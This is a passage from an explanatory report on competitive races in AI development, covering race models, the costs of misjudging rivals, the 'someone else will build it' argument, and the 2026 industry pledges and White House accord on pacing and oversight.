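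Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. Both sides then take more risks, because neither gets the full benefit of its own caution. This version is closer to AI in 2026, when several developers ran powerful models at the same time. But it has only two competitors, so it can't replace the earlier model's results on the number of teams.

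The historical evidence for the model is thin. It consists of four cases, including Sputnik, whose public launch was followed by the space race, and South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which didn't provoke a race. The South African case represents a small gap with a capable leader, which is an odd description of a country so far behind the superpowers.

### Two ways to be wrong about a rival

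A developer or government that can't see its rivals clearly can assume one that isn't there or miss one that is.

| Who bears the cost | Assuming a rival who isn't there | Missing a rival who is there |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It cuts testing, overpays for chips and staff, and gives up time it could have spent on safety | It plans a delay it can't afford, loses customers, and may rush later to catch up |
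| Government | It funds a crash programme, relaxes its rules, and may frighten another country into starting a real race | It signs an agreement that leaves out an important party, or has no defence ready |
| The public | People face the risks of a rushed system with no real race to justify them | People face a system from a developer that nobody was watching |

Albert Einstein came to see the American bomb as an error of the first kind. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him as later saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

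Which error is worse depends on who is deciding. Let *F* be the harm from racing when there is no rival and *M* the harm from failing to race against a real one. Racing is the better choice if the probability of a rival is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). After six months without any sign of its rival, Larkfield put that probability at 44 percent. If Larkfield thinks missing a rival would be three times as bad as racing against nobody, its threshold is 25 percent, so it races. If racing against nobody would be twice as bad for the public as missing a rival, the public's threshold is 67 percent, and it would prefer Larkfield to wait even if both accepted the 44 percent estimate.

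The first error also tends to last longer. People who overlook a real rival usually find out when it releases something, but no such event shows them that a rival they imagined doesn't exist. The false belief in a Soviet missile lead, for example, lasted for years.

### "Someone else will build it anyway"

Developers sometimes justify building a dangerous system by arguing that somebody else would build it if they didn't. This can be a good reason only if they can say how many others could build it, by when, and how similar the result would be.

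How much a developer can delay a system by holding back depends on how far behind the next developer is. If the gap is five months, stopping can delay the system by up to five months, which is enough time to fix some security flaws. If it is five years, the argument that someone else would build the system anyway is very weak.

The number of rivals matters because a single rival might agree to wait too, but twenty probably wouldn't all agree. The argument that rivals would continue anyway is also circular when a few leaders use it about one another. Anthropic could point to OpenAI and OpenAI to Anthropic, and each would be right about the other, but if both stopped, they could point only to the developers behind them, who were several months back.

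Similarity matters because a rival might build a weaker system, or build one more carefully or more recklessly. Suppose Larkfield's system would have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's would have an 8 percent chance. If Larkfield holds back and the rival has a 60 percent chance of going ahead, the risk is 0.6 × 8, or 4.8 percent, slightly lower than the 5 percent if Larkfield builds its own. If the rival is 90 percent likely to go ahead, the risk is 7.2 percent, and Larkfield seems to make the world safer by building.

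That calculation assumes that the rival stops once Larkfield has succeeded. If the rival is still 60 percent likely to go ahead, the total risk after Larkfield builds is about 9.6 percent, so holding back is much better. The assumption is true by definition in the race models, because the race ends when somebody wins, but it was false for reasoning models, where the first release encouraged other developers.

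### Who signed in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, since each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Their signatures didn't commit any company to slowing down. The number of signatories is about 5 percent of the 22,800 staff estimated earlier for five American developers, though some signatories worked elsewhere.

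On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for slowing AI development, and the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the proposals depended on companies cooperating and on some government regulation. Competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition were all obstacles.

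Seventeen days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. None of these four measures limits how fast a company develops AI. The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, specifies no common auditor or testing method.

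The accord's coverage depends on how close to the frontier a developer must be to matter. The table uses the lags given earlier for 1 September 2026.

| Months behind the frontier | Developers | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Up to 6 | 5 | 3 | Alibaba, Moonshot |
| Up to 7 | 8 | 5 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot |
| Up to 12 | 10 | 5 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Thinking Machines, Zhipu |

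The accord's signatories include all three companies that have held the record since GPT-4, so it covers the frontier well. No Chinese developer signed, which leaves the nearest followers badly covered. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. Amazon's Ergo model came within six months of the frontier in December. Nvidia signed although its best model was 17 months behind, and it matters to any agreement mainly as a seller of chips.

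Government officials met the signatories again on 3 December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim for their board committees to meet by the end of January. All of these deadlines fell after the meeting, so the accord had not yet produced any results that outsiders could check.

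The proposals to slow down appear to have achieved even less, with no joint limit on the pace of development. By early December, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra, though releases are an imperfect guide to the pace of research. OpenAI had also shelved one model over safety concerns, but a company can do that without any agreement with its rivals.

### If the leaders stop and the followers don't

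Suppose the six signatories had agreed to stop improving their models on 1 September 2026 and everyone else had carried on. The best outside model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the frontier had recently been improving by about 14 points a year. The table shows how long outside developers would take to catch up under different assumptions.

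| Signatories' progress, points a year | Followers' progress, points a year | Months until a follower catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 7 | 9 |
| 7 | 14 | 9 |
| 7 | 10 | 21 |

The first row may be too pessimistic. Followers would probably slow down as they ran out of things to copy, and with far less compute they would find it harder to pass the leaders than to catch them. If benchmarks overstate the followers' abilities by two points, the 4.5 months become about six. But Raschka estimated that a newer Moonshot model was only about three months behind in early December.

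If the signatories stopped completely, a follower might therefore catch up in four months to a year. That might be just enough time for Bostrom's safety measure, which takes six months. The agreement could also fail sooner, because the signatories would see the gap closing and each would want to restart before the others.

A pause by the leaders could also change how followers behave. *Safety Not Guaranteed* uses a strategic model of when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In the model, if rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind deploys a risky technology only if it catches up. A leader that pauses makes catching up easier, so it could cause the risky deployment it was trying to avoid.

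The leaders could offer the followers something in return for waiting. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses pacts in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can be self-enforcing because each side loses by breaking it. But when the rewards for being first are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is moderate. A gap of a few months between American and Chinese developers may be too small for such a pact to work.

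Governments can bring more developers into an agreement than companies can. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report on Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends that if the US government takes over the development of very advanced AI, it should track its adversaries' progress, keep the option of stopping, and develop ways to verify an international agreement, possibly with controls built into the chips. A single American project would reduce the number of American competitors to one, but would not directly affect Moonshot or Alibaba.

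If an agreement between the United States and China bound all their developers, the nearest outsider in Epoch AI's data would be Mistral. It was 20 points behind on 1 September 2026, or about 17 months at the frontier's recent rate of progress. That is nearly four times the gap in the first row of the table. But Mistral could shorten the gap by building on a Chinese open-weight model, so the agreement would also have to cover which models its members let other people download. Its members couldn't recall models they had already released.
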